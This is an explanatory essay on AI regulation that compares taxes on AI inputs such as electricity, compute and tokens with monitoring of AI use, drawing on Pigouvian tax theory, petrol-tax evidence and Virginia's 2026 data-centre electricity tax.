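# Taxing AI inputs or monitoring AI use: how the two regulatory strategies work and what each can reach

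## The two strategies and where each one acts

Artificial intelligence depends on physical inputs, namely electricity, specialised chips and data centres. Its users open accounts with AI companies and ask models to do work. A government that wants to limit the harm AI causes, or to raise money from it, can tax or restrict the inputs, for example through a levy on a data centre's electricity or a ban on exporting certain chips. It can also require companies to check who their customers are and monitor what they do.

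Input instruments rely on measures of quantity, which don't show what the inputs are used for. A meter records an hour of chip time the same way whether it was spent reading mammograms or writing fraudulent emails. Activity instruments rely on facts about who is using AI and for what purpose, so someone has to observe people to collect those facts.

### From the power plant to the harm

Developers make an AI model by *training* it, which means using computers to process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer a request is *inference*. Both use *compute*, the processing power of AI chips, which engineers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The usual unit for training is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. AI companies meter inference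 in *tokens*, small pieces of text or other data that a model reads or writes.

Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that most AI compute already went to inference, the process of producing those answers. Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90% of its own workload.

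Between the power plant and any eventual harm, the party that holds the useful figures changes several times.

| Link | What someone can count | Who has the figures | What acts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Kilowatt-hours, water | Utility | Electricity or water levy |
| Chip factory and trade | Chips, their speed and memory | Chip makers, exporters, customs | Tariff, export control, chip registry |
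| Data centre | Power capacity, chips, chip-hours rented | Operator or cloud provider | Facility tax, compute levy, reporting duty |
| Training run | FLOP | Developer, partly the cloud provider | Compute threshold |
| Finished model | Very little once copies circulate | Developer, until release | Duties on the developer |
| Customer account | Identity, owners, spending | Cloud provider or AI company | Identity check |
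| Request | Tokens, region, the text itself | AI company | Token tax, usage logging |
| Action | Messages sent, code run, purchases | AI company, customer, affected system | Filters, limits on what a model may do |
| Harm | Losses and injuries | Victims, police, courts | Liability, criminal law |

The figures at the top of the table are good. Utilities already meter the electricity and water that a data centre uses, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. But the meters cannot separate AI from everything else in the building. In their example, a search engine's results generate data that later trains AI models, so it is not obvious whether the electricity used to produce those results counts as AI use.

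Chips are also easy to count, at least while they are new. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking them from critical components to the organisations that accumulate them in bulk, using a global registry, a chain of custody and location checks after sale. Large installations are easy to notice because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. But most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company, so the owner of the hardware often doesn't decide what it computes. A *know-your-customer check* (KYC) addresses that gap. The term comes from banking and means verifying a customer's identity, and sometimes its owners and purpose, before providing a service.

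Regulators have mostly targeted training runs through a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Ansari (2026) compared these rules with Britain's emerging code of practice in *Beyond Training* and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

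The finished model is the hardest thing to count, because it is a file and files are easy to copy. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it without the maker's involvement, so the maker has no customer account to check and no requests to log. Running a single copy also takes much less hardware than training the model did.

Data is plentiful again where people use a model through its maker or a cloud company. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four count tokens for every request, identify the account behind it and keep some record of the region that handled it. None of them meters the energy a request consumes. The utility knows how much electricity the building uses and the AI company has records of each customer's requests, but no regulator could today trace a kilowatt-hour to a use.

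Further along, even the request may be a poor guide to the harm that follows. Many models now act as agents that send messages, run code or buy things, and an innocuous instruction can end in a damaging act. This comparison mostly concerns *external harm*, which falls on people other than those who chose the activity. Examples include higher electricity bills for a data centre's neighbours and fraud committed with a chatbot's help. The amount of computing is roughly related to the neighbours' bills but hardly at all to the fraud.

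### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware in a 2024 paper. They base their argument on four properties that compute has and AI's other inputs mostly lack.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips, housed in a building that uses a lot of power, requires permits and sometimes costs billions of dollars to build. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing power at the same moment. Data and algorithms are not excludable in this way, since a published method can spread without limit. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, in numbers of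 chips and in their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for researchers' talent.

The last property is that very few companies make the hardware. When the paper appeared in early 2024, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. The authors expected that these shares could change, but a rule is far easier to apply to a handful of firms than to millions of users.

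Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data and algorithms low on detectability, and a trained model low on both detectability and quantifiability. They acknowledge that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it. For regulators to learn that, the owner would have to monitor and report what its customers compute, which raises the privacy problem that a hardware rule seemed to avoid.

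None of the four properties depends on what the compute is used for. They make compute practical to regulate, but the link between an amount of compute and a danger has to be established separately, and the paper calls training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. The paper also doesn't propose hardware rules as a replacement for rules on use. It predicts that any regime for the most advanced models will regulate deployment, but argues that this would not be enough for the most severe risks, because copies of a model are hard to find and one small deployment can do disproportionate damage.

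### The token tax on the border

A *token tax*, which fits neither strategy neatly, is a tax on inference at the point of sale, charged per token or as a share of the price. In the version that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) set out in *Position*, the AI company would owe the tax, so a 10% rate on tokens billed at $1 would cost it 10 cents. The cloud provider that runs the model would check the token count and report the sum to the government. Revenue would go to the user's country rather than the country where the data centre is located.

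This looks like an input levy, but a token is not a fixed amount of anything physical. The same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in different models, and by up to fifteen times as many in one language as in another, as Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-as-a-Utility*. The work behind each token varies too. To produce the next token a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can do that once for many requests at the same time. If W is the size of that shared reading, n the number of requests served together and K the data belonging to one request alone, then one token costs

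W/n + K

in memory traffic. Ten requests that each produce T tokens cost T(W + 10K) when the chip serves them together, and 10T(W + K) when it serves them one after another. The token count is identical in both cases.

Aun and colleagues prove from this that no meter can simultaneously add up across requests, stay unaffected by other customers' activity, and match the true cost exactly. In their simulations, calibrated on real chips, plain token counting mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. A token tax therefore cannot also serve as an accurate tax on electricity or chip time.

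Irwin and colleagues see an advantage in the looser link between tokens and computation. If a developer improves its software so that the same 1,000 tokens need half the FLOP, a tax on FLOP falls by half while a token tax stays the same. The output still replaces as much human work as before. They want to tax the economic value of AI, and output is a better measure of that than computation.

The drawback of that choice is that the tax depends on records of use. The simplest version needs only a token count and a billing country, but exemptions require more information. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax tokens that consumers buy and exempt those that businesses use in production, since a tax on production would discourage investment. The collector would then have to know whether each buyer is a consumer or a business. A bill that members of the US Congress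 introduced in August 2026 would require still more information. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that deploys an open-weight model would owe the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A token count cannot establish that, so an inspector would have to find out why the company installed the software.

### How the instruments arrived

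The idea of taxing machines came first. In 2017, as the accounting firm Eide Bailly recalls, Bill Gates suggested a "robot tax" to help people who lose their jobs to automation. Legal scholars soon worked out versions of it, such as removing tax deductions for automation or imposing a levy triggered by layoffs. Controls on inputs came from security policy. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and its executive order a year later added the reporting thresholds and identity checks on foreign customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Taxation returned in 2026, with data centres the most visible target. Virginia approved a tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. By June, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*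 (2026), proposals in Washington ranged from token taxes to an excise on data-centre energy. That October, Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) sorted the possible taxes by who pays. Twelve of the 34 fall on data centres and chips, and most of the rest on data, AI companies and products, employers or wealth in general.

### Four tests

Instruments this different need a common measure, and four questions supply one.

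*Enforceability* depends on whether an authority can get the relevant figure, check it against a source other than the party that owes the duty, and act when the figure is false. An electricity levy is fairly easy to enforce because the utility reads the meter. A token tax is harder to enforce. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies could misreport their token counts, and that outsiders cannot see some of the tokens a model uses while reasoning.

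*Evasion* concerns how much of the activity can move beyond the rule's reach, and what people give up by moving it. Economists call this movement *leakage*. Computing may shift to another country, or a user may leave a monitored service for an open-weight model. Who leaves matters as much as how many leave, since a rule that loses 2% of users has failed if those are the users it was meant to reach.

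*Privacy impact* covers what information about people the instrument requires, who holds it, and how many harmless users it describes. A training run involves one developer, while a log of requests may hold the private questions of millions of people, so Ansari finds the privacy obstacles greater for monitoring individual requests than for monitoring training.

The remaining test is *reach*, meaning which harms would shrink if the instrument worked as designed. A levy can reduce strain on a local power grid because the strain grows with the kilowatt-hours used. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, doubt that a tax can do the same for rights violations such as discrimination or loss of privacy, which do not come in units that a tax could price.

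## When a tax on an input can stand in for policing a harm

Economists have studied taxes on stand-ins for harm since at least the 1970s, mostly in relation to petrol and crowded roads. They have worked out fairly exact conditions under which such a tax works, and most of these apply to compute and electricity with little change.

### A tax equal to the harm

A *corrective tax* equals the external harm that one more unit of an activity does. Economists also call it Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. Suppose a data centre pays a price p for each kilowatt-hour, which covers the cost of generating it, and the use of q kilowatt-hours costs other people h(q) dollars. Without a tax, the operator keeps using power until one more kilowatt-hour is worth only p to the business. Now add a tax of

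t = h′(q),

where h′(q) is the harm that the last kilowatt-hour does. The operator stops when one more kilowatt-hour is worth p + t, which is its full cost to everybody.

The government has to know the harm to set this tax, but not what the electricity is worth to the operator. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, regard this as the main advantage of corrective taxes. Firms know their own costs of cutting back and act on that knowledge when taxed, whereas a regulator who sets a quota has to guess those costs.

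The burden on a local power grid nearly fits the model. If each kilowatt-hour adds 2 cents to the neighbours' bills, a 2-cent tax is right whether the data centre trains AI models or stores photographs. But utilities build for the demand they expect. When a data centre uses less power than planned, as Faivre and Cen explain, utilities may recover the cost from other customers if regulators allow it. A charge on reserved capacity reflects that part of the cost better than a charge on consumption. Ohio's tariff therefore makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to twelve years, whether they use it or not.

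With fraud, a few hours of chip time do nearly all the harm, yet the tax rate is the same for every hour.

### One rate for users who differ

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single rate for users who do different amounts of harm. Let user i buy xᵢ units, each of which does hᵢ of harm to others, and let everyone pay the same tax t per unit. When t rises slightly, user i's purchases change by xᵢ′, which is normally a negative number. Each unit that the user gives up spares other people hᵢ. It also destroys some value, because the user was willing to pay t more for that unit than it cost to supply. The total change in welfare is therefore

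Σ (t − hᵢ) xᵢ′,

and the best tax is the one at which this sum is zero:

t* = Σ hᵢ xᵢ′ / Σ xᵢ′.

This is an average of the harms, weighted by how much each user cuts back when the price rises. A user who doesn't cut back has zero weight, however much harm they do.

An example with two kinds of car shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that owners of dirty cars drive less when fuel prices rise and owners of clean cars don't change their driving. The government can then set the tax at the full harm of the dirty cars and get an ideal result, since the tax doesn't alter what the clean drivers do. If instead only the clean drivers respond, the best tax is no higher than the small harm that clean cars do. A higher tax would discourage clean drivers too much and still not reduce driving by dirty cars.

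The result can be worse when users get in each other's way. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes on Diamond's paper, describes two drivers, one who cares about the toll and one who cares about traffic. Each makes driving worse for the other, yet the best toll is zero, because discouraging the first driver only makes room for the second. Something similar could happen on an AI service that is short of chips. If a tax drove away price-sensitive customers, the service would become faster for those who didn't mind the price.

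### The evidence from petrol

Petrol taxes are the best-measured case of an input tax that stands in for a harm. Cars emit very different amounts of pollution per gallon, but all drivers pay the same tax per gallon. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best uniform petrol tax removes less than a third of the deadweight loss from local air pollution. Deadweight loss is the net cost to society of driving that does more harm than it is worth.

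An earlier version of the study, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2013), used roughly 120 million records from California's vehicle emissions tests. The records include odometer readings, which made it possible to measure how driving changed when fuel prices rose. A 10% rise in the price of fuel cut driving by about 2.9% in the quarter of cars with the highest nitrogen oxide emissions, 1.6% in the next quarter and 0.6% in the third. Driving didn't fall in the cleanest quarter.

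The worst polluters respond most to the tax, which is the favourable pattern in Diamond's formula. This raised the best tax to about 50% above the average harm, but that tax removed only about 30% of the deadweight loss over the whole period and 25% in the later years.

The reason is the spread in emissions between cars. If harm per mile follows a lognormal distribution, in which most cars are fairly clean and a few are extremely dirty, the share of the loss that remains under the best uniform tax is

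1 − e^(−σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of harm. A more general version follows from the same algebra if all users respond equally to price: the share that a flat tax removes is the square of the average harm divided by the average of the squared harms. If half the cars do $1 of harm per mile and the other half $3, a flat tax of $2 removes 80% of the loss. As harm becomes concentrated in fewer users, the share falls quickly.

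Knittel and Sandler also looked for ways to improve the tax. Separate rates for each county added less than five percentage points. Scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars reduced the remaining loss by 14 points. The largest gains came from varying the tax with the type of car, especially its age, which requires the collector to know something about the user as well as the quantity taxed.

### How well the taxed quantity has to predict the harm

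If a tax can vary with some visible feature, its value depends on how well that feature predicts harm. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to measure this. The method fits a straight line that predicts the harm of each product or user from the feature the government can tax. The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in harm that the line explains, from 0 to 1. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the possible gain that the tax achieves.

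The possible gain here is measured against a flat tax set at the average harm, so an R² of zero means only that the feature adds nothing to that tax. The flat tax can still be useful, and if every kilowatt-hour does the same damage, it is already ideal.

The 2018 working paper, in which Jacobsen and colleagues set out the proof, lists three conditions:

- The harm per unit of each product stays the same when taxes change.
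- Demand responds to price in a straight line over the relevant range.
- The errors in the tax, meaning the gaps between each product's tax and its true harm, have no systematic link to how strongly buyers respond to price or to which products they treat as substitutes.

The method gave an R² of 0.29 when applied to fuel-economy rules for cars. The rules depend on how much fuel a model uses per mile, but some models last for many more miles than others, so two cars with the same rating can differ greatly in lifetime emissions. In a separate test of noise in the official fuel ratings, the imperfect ratings still achieved more than 95% of the gain. Leaving out a major cause of the harm, in this case how many miles a car lasts, reduced the gain much more than random measurement error did.

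The last condition is the doubtful one for AI misuse. People who use a model for a lucrative crime probably care less about its price than ordinary customers do, so the gap between the tax and the harm would be largest for the users who respond least to price. Jacobsen and colleagues partly solve this by weighting each product in the regression by its response to price. This again gives the best tax, but it puts very little weight on offenders who are insensitive to price.

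Another approach taxes a measure of the harm itself. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) proposes an income tax on AI programs that would rise with their scores on indices of harm, such as how often they invent facts or how much copyrighted text went into their training. The indices would resemble the environmental and social ratings that investors use for companies. This tax could suit harms that depend on how a developer builds a model, but it can't single out a criminal customer, because the score applies to the program as a whole.

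### Ten thousand accounts

A flat tax works badly when one user causes almost all the harm. In an invented example, a cloud company has 10,000 accounts that each use the same amount of compute. Of these, 9,999 do no harm, and the other is used for a fraud that costs its victims $1,000,000 and earns the attacker $50,000.

The average harm is $100 per account. A tax of $100 per account would raise $1,000,000 if everyone stayed, just enough to compensate the victims. But it wouldn't prevent the fraud, because the attacker would still keep $49,900 after paying the tax. Customers who valued the service at less than the tax would leave.

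Diamond's formula gives an even lower rate. The best tax is about $10 if the attacker responds to price a tenth as strongly as an ordinary customer, and zero if the attacker doesn't respond at all.

The tax would have to exceed $50,000 per account to make the fraud unprofitable, and at that level it would drive out nearly all the other customers. Stopping the fraud is worth $950,000 to society, or $1,000,000 if the attacker's gain doesn't count. That is at most about $100 for each of the other customers. If the service is worth more than that to them on average, beyond what they pay for it, society loses more by driving them all out than it gains by stopping the fraud.

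Better information about the accounts improves the tax very little unless it nearly identifies the attacker. All the accounts use the same amount of compute, so compute explains none of the differences in harm, and R² is zero. If the company finds a warning sign shared by 100 accounts, including the attacker's, and the government taxes those accounts at a higher rate, R² rises only to about 0.01. R² reaches 0.5 only if the company narrows the suspects to two accounts, and at that point it would be simpler to investigate both and close the attacker's.

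### Catching the offender

Monitoring works on the offender's expected punishment. The standard model comes from an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. If p is the probability of detection, s the sanction and g the gain from the offence, an offender who weighs these in money is deterred when

p × s > g.

With a gain of $50,000 and a fine of $200,000, the probability of detection has to be above 25% to deter the offender. In a version from a FindLaw legal encyclopedia entry, an offender who is caught also loses the gain, so the condition becomes p × s > (1 − p) × g and a probability above 20% is enough. Either way, the sanction falls only on the person who caused the harm, and the other 9,999 customers pay no tax.

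Monitoring means that users are watched and that somebody has to pay for the reviews. If a review costs $20 per account and always finds a fraud, checking all 10,000 accounts costs $200,000, well below the $950,000 at stake. At $100 per account, it costs $1,000,000, which is more than the fraud. Randomly checking slightly more than a quarter of the accounts at that price would still deter this attacker, for a little over $250,000. The cost per account should also include any loss of privacy, though that is much harder to measure in dollars.

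A system that reviews every account costs about the same whether there is one fraudster or a hundred. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, call this a fixed cost of enforcement. Variable costs, such as the cost of prosecutions, rise with the number of offenders. The paper shows that the best fine should be higher to reflect variable costs but that fixed costs don't directly affect it, while the best probability of detection depends on both. Because its cost is fixed, a system that reviews every account is easiest to justify where offenders are common or a single offence does great damage.

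A regulator can save money by checking less often and raising the fine, but only up to what the offender can pay. Halving the probability of detection and doubling the fine leaves p × s unchanged, but someone with $30,000 can't pay a fine of $200,000. Someone whom the police can't identify, or who lives in a country that won't cooperate, may pay nothing, in which case s is zero and punishment doesn't deter them, however likely detection is.

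Monitoring can still block the attempt. If each attempt costs the attacker k, it stops being worthwhile when

(1 − p) × g < k.

Suppose an attempt costs $1,000. The company then has to stop more than 98% of attempts before this attacker gives up. When it could rely on the fine, a detection rate of 25% was enough. Blocking fewer attempts still has some value, since each prevented fraud saves $1,000,000, but the attacker can open another account and try again. An input tax has an advantage against such attackers because the provider pays it up front, so nobody has to find the attacker afterwards. But a tax low enough for ordinary customers to afford would be tiny compared with the attacker's gain. Some proposals let firms choose between paying a levy and accepting monitoring.

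### Limits instead of taxes

So far the example has treated harm as a sum of money that a fine or a tax could offset. But some harms rise very steeply past a certain point or can't be undone, and for those a fixed limit may be safer than a fine or a tax.

The classic argument dates from 1974, when Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared the two for a regulator who is unsure what compliance will cost. A price fixes what firms pay for the last unit and leaves the quantity uncertain. A limit fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain. Let q be the amount of something good, such as clean air, with benefits B(q) and costs C(q), and let σ² now stand for the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

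Δ ≈ σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

C″ is positive and measures how quickly the cost of each further unit rises, while B″ is negative and measures how quickly the benefit falls. If C″ is 1 and B″ is −4, Δ is negative and the limit is better. If B″ is only −0.25, Δ is positive and the price is better. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both methods about equally if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

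Weitzman's example of a sharply curved benefit is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplanes. The government could offer a price for flights and see how many airlines respond, but too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. Ordering the right number is wasteful in a narrow sense, because some airlines could have supplied planes more cheaply than others, but almost anyone would prefer it to offering a price. He adds that the formula can become hugely negative far more easily than hugely positive, so planners who don't know the curves well may choose limits as a way of "avoiding very bad planning mistakes".

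The case for a price over a ceiling is stronger when many firms have different and unrelated costs, because the firms that can cut back most cheaply then make most of the cuts. Grid costs from many data centres seem to fit this case. A danger that jumps once models pass a certain level of ability looks more like the rescue flights, and it supports a ceiling. This argument justifies a ceiling on training compute only if the jump comes at a roughly known amount of compute, which regulators would have to establish separately.

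Kaplow and Shavell think economists have drawn too much from Weitzman's comparison of a limit with a tax at a single fixed rate, because they see no reason why the rate should be fixed. Governments already tax income at rates that rise with income. A quantity limit is itself a tax schedule, with zero tax up to the limit and a prohibitive tax beyond it. They show that a tax schedule equal to the expected harm at every quantity does better than any limit, even when the harm is uncertain, as long as the harm and the firm's costs are unrelated. The proof is for a single firm. When several firms cause the harm together, the right rate for each depends on what the others do, which none of them knows in advance.

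Kaplow and Shavell's argument is convincing for harms that the state can estimate and correct, because the government can raise the tax the next year if the rate turns out too low. The argument is weaker for irreversible harms, where the government may have no chance to correct a mistake and the expected harm might exceed what a company could pay. A firm can lose only what it owns, so a tax bill larger than that gives it no further reason to change its behavior. In that case, an inspector with the power to stop the activity is more useful than a higher tax rate.

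The choice between a tax and a limit also depends on which government makes it. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the model to several governments whose pollution crosses borders. When their uncertainties are independent, each government does best to apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits. A country that suffers only a small part of the harm may therefore choose a tax when all the countries together would want a limit.

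### The objection to taxing inputs at all

Critics of a compute tax have a more basic objection, which rests on a theorem from 1971. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees showed that a government with a full set of taxes on consumers shouldn't tax *intermediate goods*, the things firms buy to make other things. Suppose a hospital can pay $90 for software to read a batch of scans or $100 for an outside service to do it. A 20% tax on compute raises the price of the software to $108, so the hospital switches to the service. Society spends $10 more than necessary, and the government collects nothing. If the hospital had no alternative, the tax would end up in the price of care, and the government could have raised the same money by taxing care directly.

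Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that taxing compute would raise costs in drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and logistics, because all of them use it. He quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". He also argues that the corrective tax on compute could be negative, meaning a subsidy, because firms that build and use AI chips may benefit others by lowering costs and making new inventions possible. He doesn't press this point because he distrusts arguments from external effects, whether they favor a tax or a subsidy.

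In their theorem, Diamond and Mirrlees assume that production has constant returns to scale, so that competitive firms make no pure profit, or else that the government takes the profit. They also assume that the government can tax every final good, and they wouldn't expect the result to hold if it couldn't. AI companies and chip makers with few competitors may well earn large profits that governments tax only in part, so the theorem doesn't rule out a compute tax as firmly as critics of the tax suggest. This doesn't show that the tax is a good one. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, would instead tax income from capital more effectively. They point out that an AI tax couldn't both sharply reduce use and raise a lot of money.

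The most important exception is for external harm, because Diamond and Mirrlees assume that production does not harm consumers. When it does, the market price of the input is too low and firms use too much of it, so a corrective tax makes production more efficient. If a kilowatt-hour costs a data centre's neighbours 2 cents, the theorem is no argument against a 2-cent tax on it. If the tax is 5 cents, the other 3 cents are an ordinary tax on a production input and need some other justification. For the fraud among the 10,000 accounts, the exception allows only the rate from Diamond's formula. That rate is between zero and about $10 per account if the attacker responds to price no more than a tenth as strongly as everyone else.

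## Levies on electricity, computation and tokens

Virginia's electricity tax took effect in July 2026 and has raised its first revenue. Members of Congress have since proposed a national electricity tax, a tax on what data centres earn from their customers, and a tax on tokens. The three proposals rely on different measurements, so they differ in where they are easy to enforce and where they are easy to avoid.

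### Virginia's tax on electricity

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) taxes the electricity data centres use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until the end of June 2028. It defines a data centre as a facility whose main services are storing, managing and processing digital data, with equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling. The definition doesn't mention AI, so all data centres pay the same rate.

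A utility that supplies a data centre adds the tax to the bill as a separate line and passes the money to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. Operators can't avoid the tax by building their own power plants, because the law covers self-supplied electricity too. Those that supply their own power must pay the commission directly each month and report their usage every quarter to the state's environmental agency, which verifies it with the commission. Enforcement is strongest for electricity from a utility, because the utility reads the meter and doesn't owe the tax, whereas operators that supply their own power report their own usage.

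A site that draws a constant 500 megawatts uses 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours a year, on which the tax is about $48 million. The tax per chip is tiny. Each chip in the cluster of Nvidia H100s described earlier accounts for about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling. If cooling brings that to 1.5 kilowatts, the tax is 1.65 cents per chip-hour. That would add about 0.8% to the price of a chip that rents for $2 an hour, or 0.4% at $4 an hour. A fraudster who rented ten of these chips for a full day would pay about $4 more.

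The tax is better aimed at harm to the local grid, but still rough. In *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, an analysis for the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, Donnellan (2026) points out that the rate doesn't vary with location, emissions or time of day. Cutting a site's load by one megawatt all year saves an operator about $96,000 in tax, but moving the same work away from peak hours saves nothing, even though that may be what the grid most needs. The revenue goes into the state's general fund, with no share reserved for power lines or household bills.

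### What happens above the cap

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax. The commission refunds any excess to operators, minus its administrative costs, in proportion to what each paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax raises $600 million when data centres use 54.5 terawatt-hours in a year, equivalent to a constant load of 6.23 gigawatts.

Beyond that point, the industry's total bill stops rising with its electricity use. If all data centres together use Q kilowatt-hours and one operator uses q, that operator's tax after the refund is

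$600 million × q/Q,

ignoring administrative costs. The effective rate is therefore $600 million divided by Q. It is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour if the industry uses 60 terawatt-hours and 0.5 cents if it uses 120.

An individual operator still has some reason to save power, because using more increases its share of the bill. One more kilowatt-hour costs it

($600 million / Q) × (1 − q/Q).

When the industry uses 60 terawatt-hours, an operator that uses a fifth of it pays 0.8 cents in tax on its next kilowatt-hour, and the other operators' tax bills fall by a combined 0.8 cents. Virginia's rate falls as the industry grows, but a tax meant to correct for grid strain should have a rising rate if each new data centre burdens the grid more than the last.

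Revenue may fall short of the cap at first. Data centres in Virginia used about 5,050 megawatts in 2024, according to News From The States, which cites a state estimate based on forecasts of peak demand. A constant load of that size would raise about $487 million a year, so their electricity use would have to grow by 23% to reach the cap. The state budget nevertheless assumes the full $600 million in both years.

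The first collection was much smaller. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reported that officials were still "optimistic" about the annual target. A few days later, the commission told a state Senate committee that July and August should have brought in about $100 million, but the state had collected about $26 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*).

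At the legal rate, $26 million corresponds to an average load of about 1.6 gigawatts, less than a third of the 2024 estimate. Data centres almost certainly didn't cut their use by that much. The shortfall seems more likely to come from late payments or from data centres that the utilities hadn't yet identified. The law didn't build in a delay, since it required the first payment to cover everything owed since 1 July. Taxing electricity requires someone to decide which meters belong to taxable buildings, even though metering itself is simple.

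### The bargain behind the tax

Virginia introduced its electricity tax while keeping a much larger tax break for the same industry. Data centres that meet investment and employment conditions pay no sales tax on equipment until at least 2035. Lawmakers considered abolishing this exemption during the 2026 budget negotiations (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Operators reported that it saved them about $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than three times the maximum the electricity tax can raise.

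TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the result as essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for. The result also has some support in economic theory, because the state leaves equipment untaxed, as Diamond and Mirrlees would advise for a production input, and taxes a stand-in for local harm. But the law does not base the rate of 1.1 cents on an estimate of that harm, and the cap is unrelated to it.

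Part of the tax revenue has helped lower health insurance costs for about 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built. The state gains nothing from additional electricity use once collections reach the cap, but below the cap, a successful effort to save power would cause a budget shortfall.

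One alternative is to give the tax proceeds to household electricity customers, who bear the cost. Beyer (2026), in *Cornett says he'll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state's*, reported on a Republican plan to do this. Leaders of the state Senate thought it unlikely to pass. The tax may change anyway, because a legislative study of the exemption and of other ways to raise money from data centres is due by 15 December 2026.

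### Three federal proposals

The nearest federal equivalent is the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August. It would tax data centres with a power capacity or peak load above one megawatt at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, with no cap, refund or expiry date. In Virginia the combined state and federal rate would be 2.1 cents, and the 500-megawatt site would owe about $92 million a year before any state refund.

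Andrea Salinas' *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026) projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 terawatt-hours of taxable use. The money would be split equally among land conservation, low-income housing, hazardous-waste clean-up, roads and public transport, and loan guarantees for energy projects. None of it would directly reduce the electricity bills of a data centre's neighbours. A site running constantly at just over the one-megawatt threshold would owe about $88,000 a year, while one just below it would owe nothing, and the bill has no rule for operators who divide a site in two.

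Senator Ron Wyden, also an Oregon Democrat, would tax receipts instead of electricity. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) outlines an excise at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts of data centres in the United States. It would exempt internet infrastructure, small company IT departments and small local operators. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024.

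Receipts are easy to find when one company sells computing to another, but there are none when a company uses its own data centre for its own AI service. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore calculate minimum receipts by adding part of the cost of buildings and equipment to annual expenses such as wages and electricity, then adding a profit margin. The company would pay tax on the higher of its actual and calculated receipts. If the rules counted $600 million of costs and added a 20% margin, the data centre's calculated receipts would be $720 million. A 2% tax would come to $14.4 million, even if the data centre sold no computing.

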